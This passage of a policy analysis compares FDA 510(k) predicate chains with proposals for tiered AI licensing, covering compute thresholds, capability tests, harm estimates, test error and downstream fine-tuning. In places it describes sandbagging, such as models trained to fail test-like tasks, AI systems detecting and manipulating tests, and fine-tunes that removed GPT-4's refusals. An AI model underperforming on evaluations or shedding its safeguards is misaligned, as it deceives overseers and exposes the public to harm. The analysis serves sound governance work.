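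Hines and colleagues also report a case in which a single comparison was enough. ReGen made the Menaflex, a collagen implant to replace damaged knee cartilage. The FDA initially put it in class III, so ReGen ran a two-year randomised trial, which found no benefit on any of its three main clinical measures. The company then applied through 510(k), describing the implant as a surgical mesh, which let it seek clearance by comparison with existing meshes despite the trial results. The FDA refused twice and agreed on the third attempt, in December 2008, although one of its reviewers had pointed out that none of the predicate meshes went into a weight-bearing joint. The agency's own inquiry later criticised the decision and described intense pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

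AI products now go through the same system. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) covers all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, three-quarters of them in radiology. All but nine used 510(k). Together they cited 141 different primary predicates, 50 of which were not on the FDA's list of AI devices. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years.

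A manufacturer can have good reason to cite a conventional device as the predicate for an AI device. If both measure the same thing in the same scan, comparing their results may be the best test available. But AI can fail in ways that conventional devices don't, such as working less well for patients who differ from those in its training data, and a conventional predicate has no record of these failures. Outsiders can seldom judge how well the comparison dealt with them. Only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both the share of sick patients and the share of healthy patients that the device identified correctly, and only 26 gave the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests.

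The study goes back only one generation, and it doesn't measure how different each device was from its predicate. In *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at AI products for intensive care, 24 of which had come through 510(k). Most differences from the predicates were small, such as a new algorithm, an extra source of data or a narrower group of patients. Three products had predicates meant for different conditions, parts of the body and types of image.

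### Recalls and recalled predicates

Tracing studies can show how much a family of devices has changed, but not whether its members are unsafe. To assess safety, researchers have mostly used recalls. JAMA published two large studies in January 2023, which Schmitt (2023) summarised for RAPS in *Expert*.

One study covered 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11% of them, or 4,007, later had a class I or class II recall. Of the recalled devices, 6.1% had cited a predicate that also had a recall. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite the same study for an estimate that 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate. If the two percentages use the same definition, about 16% of the devices with a recalled predicate were recalled themselves, compared with about 11% of the rest. That is a real difference, but most devices with a recalled predicate were not recalled, and most recalled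 devices had no recalled predicate.

The other study looked at 156 devices that had class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. About 44% of them had predicates with class I recalls. The study concluded that devices with such predicates run a substantially higher risk, and it called for safeguards against using these predicates.

Eric Henry, an adviser on device regulation at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that the results were a warning to manufacturers but not an indictment of the programme. Companies often issue a "recall" to correct a product that stays on sale, and the corrected product may be sound. A recall may also result from a change the manufacturer made after another device had cited the product as a predicate.

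The link could also arise without inheritance, because a device and its predicate are usually the same sort of product. If a faulty infusion pump can kill a patient, pumps will have more class I recalls than bandages, and a recalled pump will often have a recalled pump as its predicate even if the two share no flaw. To show that flaws pass down a family, a study would have to compare the cause of each device's recall with the cause of its predicate's recall.

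### Whether the chains cause the failures

Most cleared devices are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, a 2021 study of devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, estimated that a 510(k) device had a 12.6% chance of any recall within nine years and a 0.9% chance of a class I recall. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found lower rates, with recalls for 197 of 3,194 devices (6.2%), only 11 of them class I.

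The 2021 study also found that devices with premarket approval were more likely to be recalled. Within nine years, they had a 32.0% chance of any recall and a 5.8% chance of a class I recall. This doesn't show that full review makes devices more dangerous, because the FDA reserves it mainly for products that can kill when they fail, and the comparison therefore mixes the effect of the review with the risk of the product.

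An older dispute involves the same confusion. In 2011 Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113 recalls of the most serious kind between 2005 and 2009 and found that 80 (71%) involved 510(k) devices. They argued that premarket approval protected patients better. Shapiro (2014), a food and drug lawyer in Washington, replied in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* that about 98% of the devices the FDA reviews before sale come through 510(k), so 71% is less than their share. Devices with premarket approval make up about 2% of those reviewed but accounted for 19% of the recalls. Shapiro is right that the original count doesn't show which route is safer. His comparison doesn't show that 510(k) is safer either, and he concedes in a footnote that a proper study would have to control for the risk of the device.

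Recalls are also an incomplete measure of harm. Zargar and Carr point out that companies often stop selling a flawed mesh without any recall. They accept that some injuries came from poor surgical technique or the ordinary risks of an operation, which no review of the mesh would have prevented.

None of this evidence shows that a long chain is dangerous in itself. Nearly every mesh has a long ancestry, including those that never caused trouble, so regulators can't use the number of ancestors to tell good meshes from bad ones. The Pathwork chain was short, yet it moved further from its origin than many long ones. Lefkovich and Rothenberg say that they identified creep without testing whether it was a problem, and that some creep is necessary for devices to improve. For an AI licence, this suggests that the number of versions since the last full review is a poor guide to risk. A regulator would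 learn more from how much the model has changed and whether anyone has tested the current version as a whole.

The Institute of Medicine was more critical of 510(k) in 2011. The FDA had asked it how to improve the process, and it recommended replacing it. The institute said 510(k) could not become a real evaluation of safety and effectiveness as long as the test was equivalence to any earlier cleared device. Its committee based this argument on logic more than on injuries, and said that it saw no public health crisis and was not suggesting that any cleared device was unsafe.

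Shapiro calls the concern theoretical and the legal analysis out of date. In his view, the committee described the programme as it stood in the early 1980s, before Congress wrote the present definition of equivalence into law in 1990. The types of device on sale in 1976 have been in use for decades, so doctors know their weaknesses. He compares the system to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent and the precedents stay current. Reviewers can ask for data on any problem found in earlier devices. The FDA can move a whole type of device to class III, and it has cancelled about 100 clearances since the programme began.

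Shapiro's case is strongest for simple, well-understood products. It assumes that reviewers can usually assess the safety of a moderate-risk device in parts, checking such things as materials, electrical safety and mechanical strength separately, with tests of the whole system where needed. Each feature of the ASR XL hip had a precedent, but the combination failed. Shapiro would answer that the hip was a class III device that should never have been in the programme. That is fair as a matter of law, but a class II device can combine features too, and his argument then depends on reviewers noticing when the whole device needs its own test.

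### What the FDA has tried to repair

Critics and defenders agree that the public records need improving. Zargar and Carr want the FDA to publish complete family trees of devices, and Lefkovich and Rothenberg would use these to decide where to demand a small clinical trial. Shapiro wants the agency to post its reviewers' memoranda explaining their decisions. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, adds that the relationships between devices are so complicated that even manufacturers have difficulty working out which predicate applies to their own. Almarie and colleagues still had to extract the predicates of the 2024 AI devices by hand.

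The FDA's 2014 guidance rejects split predicates, a rule about mismatched intended uses. Ardaugh and his co-authors applied the term to the ASR XL more broadly, to mean a device that takes different features from different predicates. DePuy's seven predicates were all parts of hip replacements, so the device might well have passed the FDA's rule. Lefkovich and Rothenberg also found that most of their "leap" devices had used several ordinary predicates, not split ones. The da Vinci Si dates from before the 2014 guidance, so we can't tell from its family whether reviewers have become stricter since.

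In late 2018 the FDA began pushing for newer predicates, having found that about 20% of the devices it cleared by comparison between 2015 and 2018 relied on a predicate more than ten years old. It did not consider these devices unsafe, but it worried that they lacked newer improvements, and it planned to publicise them. Shapiro (2019), in *Does the 510(k) Program Need Predicate Modernization?*, thought this unnecessary. In two samples totalling 400 clearances, the median predicate was a little over four years old, since a manufacturer with a modern product saves work by citing a modern predicate. Citing an old predicate can also be harmless. One company redesigned a bone screw because the heads were breaking off, and it cited a screw from 1982 as the predicate. In tests, the new screw was significantly stronger.

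The tracing studies provide a better reason for doubt, which is that a recent predicate has had less time for its faults to appear. The predicates of the new meshes were 4.5 years old on average, and the three recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls. Requiring recent predicates also doesn't shorten a chain, because the family then gains a link every few years. The policy may improve performance, but it doesn't fix predicate creep.

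The FDA's September 2023 draft guidance on choosing predicates deals with safety more directly, advising manufacturers to prefer a predicate with no unresolved safety problems and no recall for a design flaw. It is only advice, and the FDA's plans for 2026 still listed it as unfinished. It would also address only part of the problem Zargar and Carr found, since the recalled meshes were usually not the immediate predicates.

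The FDA has acted most forcefully by removing some products from 510(k). For metal-on-metal hips, it began in May 2011 by ordering manufacturers to study how patients were doing, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). In 2016, it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, 40 years after the law that was meant to bring this about.

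Pelvic mesh followed a similar course. Surgeons implanted it through the vagina to treat prolapse, in which the pelvic organs drop out of place. After years of injury reports and lawsuits, the FDA proposed in 2014 to move this use from class II to class III, and it finalized the change in January 2016. When Zargar and Carr published in 2018, no manufacturer had applied for premarket approval. In April 2019 the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for this purpose because they had not shown that it was reasonably safe and effective.

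This is the clearest evidence that any of the repairs worked, in the sense that requiring direct proof removed products that had stayed on the market through comparison with existing ones. The removal came more than a decade after the FDA first publicly warned about the products, in 2008. The requirement also covered only two of the 37 groups into which the FDA sorts surgical mesh, and the others continued to reach the market through 510(k).

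## Choosing what the tiers measure and placing a model in one

The FDA could move pelvic mesh to a higher class because it was clear which products were pelvic mesh. AI models don't come in ready-made groups. One general-purpose model may write poems, explain chemistry and find security flaws, so a regulator has to sort models by some measure. The main candidates are the compute used to train the model, its results on capability tests, the harm it is likely to cause, and the size or spending of its developer.

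A licensing scheme will probably need more than one measure. Compute and spending are fairly easy to check, so a regulator can use them to decide which models to look at first. Test results are the best basis for assigning a model to a tier. Estimates of harm help the regulator decide where to set the thresholds between tiers, but they are too uncertain to place a particular model.

### Training compute

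Current laws mostly classify models by training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (FLOP). The developer must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. It adds duties for developers above that threshold whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million but, like the AI Act, doesn't require a licence for models that cross it.

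A developer can calculate compute before training starts, and the owner of the data centre can check the figure afterwards. For a conventional model, the total number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU threshold, while 17 trillion tokens would put it just over. A developer can therefore stay below the threshold by stopping training slightly early, with very little loss of capability.

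Training compute has also become a worse guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, make this case against SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Its supporters wanted to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. But in September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning (training by reward) and to working longer on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Such models also improve when users give them more thinking time, which doesn't count as training.

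Besides missing some models it should cover, the compute threshold covers some it shouldn't. As compute gets cheaper, more ordinary models will cross it, which is why an amendment to SB 1047 added a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million.

Regulators would also have to decide which compute counts toward the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to generate synthetic training data, the part of a failed run that the developer has to repeat, or an experimental technique that brings no improvement. Developers near the threshold will favour whichever answer gives the lower total, and states may adopt different answers. Counting is even harder when other companies fine-tune the model.

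These objections are strong against using compute to set tiers, but weaker against using it as a first filter. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer pays for a round of tests. Missing a dangerous model is worse, so a regulator that uses compute also needs a way to call in models below the threshold, as the European Commission has.

### Results on capability tests

A capability test can catch a dangerous model however its developer built it, including a small model that a compute threshold would miss. The large AI companies already use capability thresholds, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines as the points at which an ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Matthew Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR compared twelve company frameworks and found such thresholds in nine.

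The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI's thresholds come from its April 2025 framework and Google DeepMind's from its September 2025 framework, both as Anterola and colleagues quoted them in July 2026. The last two rows come from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic's website still listed as current in December.

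| Company and level | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives novices meaningful help to make a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically |
| OpenAI, Critical | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or does all the engineering alone | Builds attacks on many well-protected critical systems alone, or invents and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal |
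| Google DeepMind, single level | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | None |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons | None |

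The three companies' lower thresholds are similar for biology but differ more for cyberattacks. OpenAI's cyberattack thresholds depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much harm would follow, so a model can cross OpenAI's without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic once listed cyberattacks as a category whose exact threshold was not yet clear, then dropped the category in version 3.0.

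This difference mattered in April 2026. One of the best public tests of cyber ability is a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and control. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI classified it as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, which triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy because the policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic takes precautions anyway, such as limiting direct access to the later Mythos 5.1 to people and organisations it has vetted, but outsiders can't hold a company to a threshold it hasn't set.

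Some company thresholds would be hard to use in a licence because they don't describe a single model. A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research by being able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. But Anthropic would also treat the threshold as met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause. If progress is normally equivalent to a 9-fold increase in scale each year, doubling the speed means about an 81-fold increase a year. A regulator might not be able to measure the speed-up until well after it had to decide on the model.

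None of the thresholds in the table comes with a named test and a score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A licence would need to be more specific, but this would also tell developers exactly what to stay below. They could lower a model's score by giving it poor tools during the test, stopping each attempt early, or training it to fail tasks that resemble the test. The regulator can make this harder by running some tests itself and keeping their content secret.

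### Expected harm

Two models with the same test score can carry different risks if one is free to download and the other is available only to vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues try to account for this by estimating the extra harm that each form of release would cause in an average year. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts (*N*) by the chance of success (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*). They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and scale it by a factor for the form of release (*s*):

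added harm = *s* × [(*N* × *P* × *h* with AI) − (*N* × *P* × *h* without AI)]

The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, and lower if access is restricted. It can be above 1 if anyone can download the model, because users can then copy it and remove its safeguards.

Suppose that criminals make 10,000 ransomware attacks a year without AI, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly harm is $200 million. With a new model open to the public, they make 12,000 attacks and 3% succeed, so the harm is $360 million, of which the model has added $160 million. If vetting customers multiplies the added harm by 0.05, it falls to $8 million. If free downloads multiply it by 1.5, it rises to $240 million. With a threshold of $100 million, the model would be in the lower tier if customers were vetted and in the higher tier if it were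 open to the public or free to download.

Every input in this example is a guess, and small errors matter. If the attacks' success rate with AI is 2.5% instead of 3%, the added harm from public access falls from $160 million to $100 million, which is exactly the threshold.

An attack usually has to get through a series of steps, so its estimated chance of success is the product of the estimates for each step. If there are five steps and each succeeds half the time, the whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that makes one of those steps certain doubles that to about 6%. Where attackers have alternative routes, such as a deceptive email or a software flaw, their chance of getting in is higher than for either route alone.

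Anterola and colleagues applied the method to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI (range $100 billion to $1 trillion), and calculated that public access to the model would add about $68 billion a year. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

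The starting figure comes from earlier research, and the evidence on the model's ability comes from the simulated network. Most of the rest is the researchers' own judgement. They divided the $500 billion among ten types of attack so that the parts added up, and they had no measured values for the release factors. They acknowledge this and are confident of only one result, that public access adds more than $1 billion in harm. That seems reasonable, since the estimate would have to be nearly 70 times too high for the conclusion to change. The estimate also leaves out the help that AI gives defenders, which is an important omission, but even if defenders cancelled out all the added harm from low-skill attacks, about $18 billion would remain.

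The $1 billion line is less well supported. It comes from SB 53, where it refers to the damage from a single incident, but the $68 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. A model could exceed the line through many frauds without making a catastrophe likely.

Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to propose a number for biology. Existing tests mostly cover the early stages of making a weapon, such as planning and finding published methods. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with the later stages of stabilising and spreading it.

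A developer could stay below a harm threshold by choosing favourable assumptions, especially about how well it vets customers. To check those assumptions, an inspector would need data on how often false identities get through, how often users defeat the safeguards, and how well the company protects the model from theft. Some of this data may not exist, and companies hold most of what does. Expected harm is therefore more useful for setting thresholds than for placing models in tiers. Anterola and colleagues use it to set thresholds, and for cyberattacks they propose a simpler trigger that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to add safeguards once its model completed the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero.

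### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these measurements. They propose a law covering companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or compute, whichever models those companies make. US regulators already supervise companies in this way in finance and insurance, where risky products also change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict the duties should be.

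Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that spending is easier to define than training compute and less tied to one way of building models. Some risks, such as the theft of a company's research secrets or sabotage by an employee, also don't belong to any particular model. Dangerous abilities are likely to appear during training, before there is a finished model to classify, and experts still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation's main job, at least for now, is to help the government and the public learn about these risks, and a regulator that supervises the whole company can start learning earlier.

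This is a good way to decide whom to supervise, but it doesn't put models into tiers. A company that spends $10 billion a year may release both a harmless translation model and one that can attack power grids. The same duties would be either too heavy for the translation model or too light for the other. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some requirements can depend on a model's properties, so the two approaches are compatible.

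Small developers are harder to cover. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and come from five to ten US companies. That justifies starting with those companies. But a spending threshold will miss a dangerous model if a small team builds it with cheaper methods, or if a small company makes it by modifying another developer's released model.

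Companies can also stay below a threshold by dividing the work among affiliates, using a partner's data centre, or moving spending into the next year. An auditor can find much of this in company accounts if the law counts related companies together, as SB 53 does for revenue.

Revenue and spending thresholds also catch different companies, because a laboratory can spend a great deal on research before it sells anything. The FRONTIER Act, one of the House proposals for blocking dangerous models, sorts developers into tiers and creates a public registry for those in the "large" tier and above. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, predicts that the registry will reveal more about Safe Superintelligence, which had been valued at $32 billion while its website contained about 320 words. A revenue threshold alone could miss such a company.

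### A proposal for official hazard levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper with no named sponsor, proposes official hazard levels to replace the companies' separate thresholds. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels together and test them against real incidents. They would have six months to publish the levels and a plan for applying them. Federal examiners would work inside the companies developing the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models, and check during development whether the safeguards matched the risk.

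Examiners with that access could deal with several of the problems above. For example, they could see how a company runs its tests and whether it stopped them early. Common levels would also prevent a company from gaining an advantage by setting its own threshold higher than its competitors do.

However, the proposal doesn't say what would put a model into a level. Its nuclear precedent sorts facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, which an inspector can measure, but AI has no comparable quantity. The six-month timeline also looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposed federal framework and concludes that neither the methods for evaluating severe risks nor a system of certified assessors exists yet. It predicts that developing them will take years.

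### Drawing out a model's full ability

Once a regulator has chosen a test, it has to make sure the model performs at its best. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the tester gave it poor instructions or too few tools, or stopped too soon. Criminals and foreign governments may put more effort into a model than its tester did.

On the simulated network, success rises with the number of tokens a model may use, roughly the amount of work it may do. Raising this budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and researchers saw no sign of a limit. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed with more. The regulator should fix the budget in advance so that results are comparable, and should also test at several budgets because the trend gives some idea of what a richer attacker could achieve.

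The tester needs a version of the model without its safeguards. Otherwise a dangerous model can get a low score by refusing to answer, and the regulator learns little about what a thief or a skilled user could do with it. Published scores often come from models with safeguards on. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page, gives most results for the company's more widely available models this way. Such results are useful to customers, who will use the models in that form, but not to a regulator choosing a tier.

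According to Anthropic's policy, AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A regulator therefore can't treat a low score as proof of low ability, even when the developer is honest.

### Test error and safety margins

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate accurately. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Britain's AI Security Institute first reported 3 successes out of 10 for Mythos Preview and later 6 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

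Anterola and colleagues try to allow for this in their cyber trigger. A model meets the trigger when the lower end of the statistical range for its success rate is above zero, which they intend as protection against a single lucky result. But with their method, one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero, so the rule is the same as "at least one success". That may still be a sensible rule, since one genuine success proves that the model can do the task. A regulator that wants protection against flukes needs a stricter rule. Requiring the lower end to exceed 5%, for example, would take 3 successes out of 10, and GPT-5.5 would not have met that requirement.

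For public safety, the opposite error, underestimating a model's success rate, matters more. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. With 30 attempts, the chance falls to about 4%. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 failures and no successes. Anterola and colleagues list several earlier models as having a rate below 5% after only 10 or 15 failures, which are too few to support that claim.

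Tests also become too easy as models improve. The best models score about 93% on Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, so it can no longer distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. The simulated network may become too easy as well. In 2024 GPT-4o completed fewer than 2 of its 32 steps on average, although with a smaller budget, while the best models of April 2026 completed 22. An easy test can still show that a model has crossed a low threshold, but the regulator needs a harder test for the next tier, preferably before any model reaches that tier.

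All this is a reason to act before a model's measured score reaches the threshold. In the opening example, the threshold was 50. Suppose the test has a standard error of 3 points, meaning that a measured score typically differs from the model's true score by about that much. If the regulator acts at 45, a model whose true score is 50 has about a 5% chance of scoring below 45 and avoiding the heavier duties. If skilled users can also get 5 more points out of a model than the tester can, the regulator should act at 40. The original model scored exactly 40, so it would have faced the heavier duties from the start. The later changes of 2 points each would have been smaller than the test's standard error, so a comparison of two versions could easily have missed them.

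The disadvantage of a margin is that it will impose heavy duties on some models that don't need them. *Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* suggests that, for biology, companies keep the main thresholds and add warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to making a weapon the model has reduced. If duties also rose gradually, a developer would gain less by staying just below any one line. But the regulator would have more lines to define and defend, and the present ones are already hard to apply.

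### Who has to prove what

Even good tests will leave some models close to a threshold. If the regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, an unclear result puts the model in the lower tier, so the developer benefits from weak tests. Requiring the developer to prove that the model is below the threshold puts unclear cases in the higher tier and gives the developer a reason to pay for better tests. The second rule suits a licence better, since the developer has the model, the data and most of the expertise.

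Companies have sometimes applied this rule to themselves. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology but treated the model as High anyway. Anthropic did much the same in May 2025, when it provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed the lower biology threshold.

Anthropic's current policy recommends that developers at each threshold make a "strong argument" that their models won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It says that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good evidence, and that third parties would probably be the best judges. Third-party review matters because when a company both makes the argument and decides whether it is good enough, it is unclear who bears the burden of proof.

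No developer can prove that a model will never do something, so the regulator also has to say how much evidence is enough. For the simulated attack, it might require the model to fail 59 times in a row, with safeguards off and a fixed budget. The regulator can't reduce every risk to a rule this simple, but a developer should know before testing begins what would put its model in the lower tier.

Caution also limits what users can do. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the widely available counterpart of Mythos 5, it deliberately blocked almost all questions about biology, according to *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards*. Dangerous work can look like ordinary research, so blocking it also blocks much ordinary research. A developer in the higher tier should therefore be able to present new evidence and have its duties reduced.

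### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about two earlier versions, without much confidence. It called the judgement on Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held the judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". A licence with a single threshold would have recorded all three versions only as below it. If the law put the burden of proof on the developer, a regulator could reasonably have asked for more evidence on Mythos 5, or put it in the higher tier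 until the evidence arrived.

The wording of the threshold also changed during 2026. In April it covered models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic said at the time that many existing models already did this if "significantly help" was read literally, and that it would probably revise the text. By July the threshold was stricter about the help, since a model had to be able to replace scarce experts, but looser about the weapons, which had to be only as destructive as COVID-19. The revision may well have made the threshold clearer, but a model like Mythos 5 could plausibly meet the April wording and not the July wording. Regulators would need rules for such changes.

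The evidence is hard to gather again for every version. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test it found for the higher threshold, an RNA sequence design task, dated from May 2026. Studies with human experts may better show whether a model can replace those experts, but they take time, and a company that releases several versions a year will be tempted to rely on results from an earlier one.

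Mowshowitz's doubt is therefore compatible with agreeing about Mythos 5.2, because a test can place today's model correctly without showing that the next one will be far above the threshold. A safety margin helps if ability rises gradually, but a large enough jump between tests will take a model past both the margin and the threshold. The only way to catch such a jump is to test the new model before release, however far below the threshold its predecessor was.

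## Fine-tunes and other changes made by outsiders

A regulator can place a model in the right tier and still not know what people will be using a year later, because someone else may have changed it. A *downstream modifier* is a person or company that changes a model another developer made. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) gives an idea of how many there are. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000, and many seem to be altered versions of existing ones. About 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models in early 2023, and 18,000 did by the end of the year.

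Most changes made by outsiders are useful. The original developer seldom has the time or specialist knowledge to adapt its model for a hospital or a bank. But some changes make a model more dangerous, and they can cost very little.

### How a cheap change can have a large effect

Training a model from scratch takes a lot of compute because the model has to acquire all its general knowledge. A fine-tune starts with that knowledge in place. Training the model from the earlier compute example on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it on another 100 million tokens, about as much text as several hundred books, takes about 6 × 10^19, or 150,000 times fewer.

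Removing safeguards can be cheap too. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can undo this while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. Williams and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that show how hard this is to prevent. In one, researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, getting past the checks on their training data and on the model's answers. In another, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets accidentally weakened a model's safeguards. A modifier may therefore release a less safe model without knowing it.

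Other changes, such as adding tools or other scaffolding, need no training. Outsiders can also have the model try a problem many times and keep the best answer. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, which is a big improvement if the user can recognise a correct answer.

*Merging* combines the parameters of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and takes almost no new computation. *Distillation* trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can gain some of the stronger model's ability without anyone repeating the stronger model's training.

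Davidson and colleagues compared such changes in 2023 by estimating how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most of the techniques they studied matched the effect of training with more than five times the original compute, and many matched more than 20 times. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute. If those figures held for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, a modifier could use less than 3 × 10^23 operations to match a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 on some tasks.

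The figures may not hold for current models. Developers now build some of these techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning, into their own models, so a modifier has less to gain. The gains also applied to particular benchmarks and don't necessarily add up when someone combines several techniques. But larger token budgets improved results in the 2026 tests on the simulated company network, which shows that large gains without training are still possible. A regulator would need similar measurements for fine-tuning, on current models and dangerous tasks, before it could say how much compute is too little to matter.

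### The European one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out when someone who changes a model becomes responsible for the changed version under the EU AI Act. The Act places most duties on a model's *provider*, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

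Because that is hard to judge, the Commission uses compute as an indicator. A modifier normally becomes a provider if

compute used for the change > ⅓ × training compute of the original model.

The rule applies only to modifiers who act independently of the original provider. If a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, it may be unclear who made the change. The Commission says control of the model's parameters may be an important factor.

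A modifier that doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it uses a fallback figure. If the original model poses systemic risk, the figure is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22. The fallback is usually stricter than the main rule, because most models in each group took more compute to train than the 10^25 or 10^23 operations on which the fallback is based. A modifier can therefore gain by finding out how much compute the original developer used.

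A modifier that becomes a provider must document its change, publish a summary of the training data it added and have a policy for complying with copyright law. If it is outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there. These duties cover only the change. If the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

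The European Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed amount because the same fine-tuning data requires more compute on a larger model. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is equivalent to about 5 trillion tokens of further training. Few modifiers train on anywhere near that much. The Commission says in its published Q&A that the high threshold will exempt most fine-tuning, and presents this as support for innovation.

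The rule also depends on what counts as compute. If a modifier uses a model to generate private training data, the Commission counts the compute used to generate it, including any data the modifier discards. For a merged model, it counts the compute used to train all the combined parameters toward the model's total. It is less clear how the one-third test applies to a merge, since the modifier may not have trained anything. In distillation, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to train the stronger model. Someone who distils a model from scratch will usually be the provider of a new model anyway, but the new model's compute may be well below 10^25 even if much of its ability came from a model trained with far more than that.

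Giving a model new tools or software adds no training compute. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* points out that the threshold may be inadequate for such changes, which can alter a model's behaviour and risks without extensive computation. The same is true of a small fine-tune that removes safeguards.

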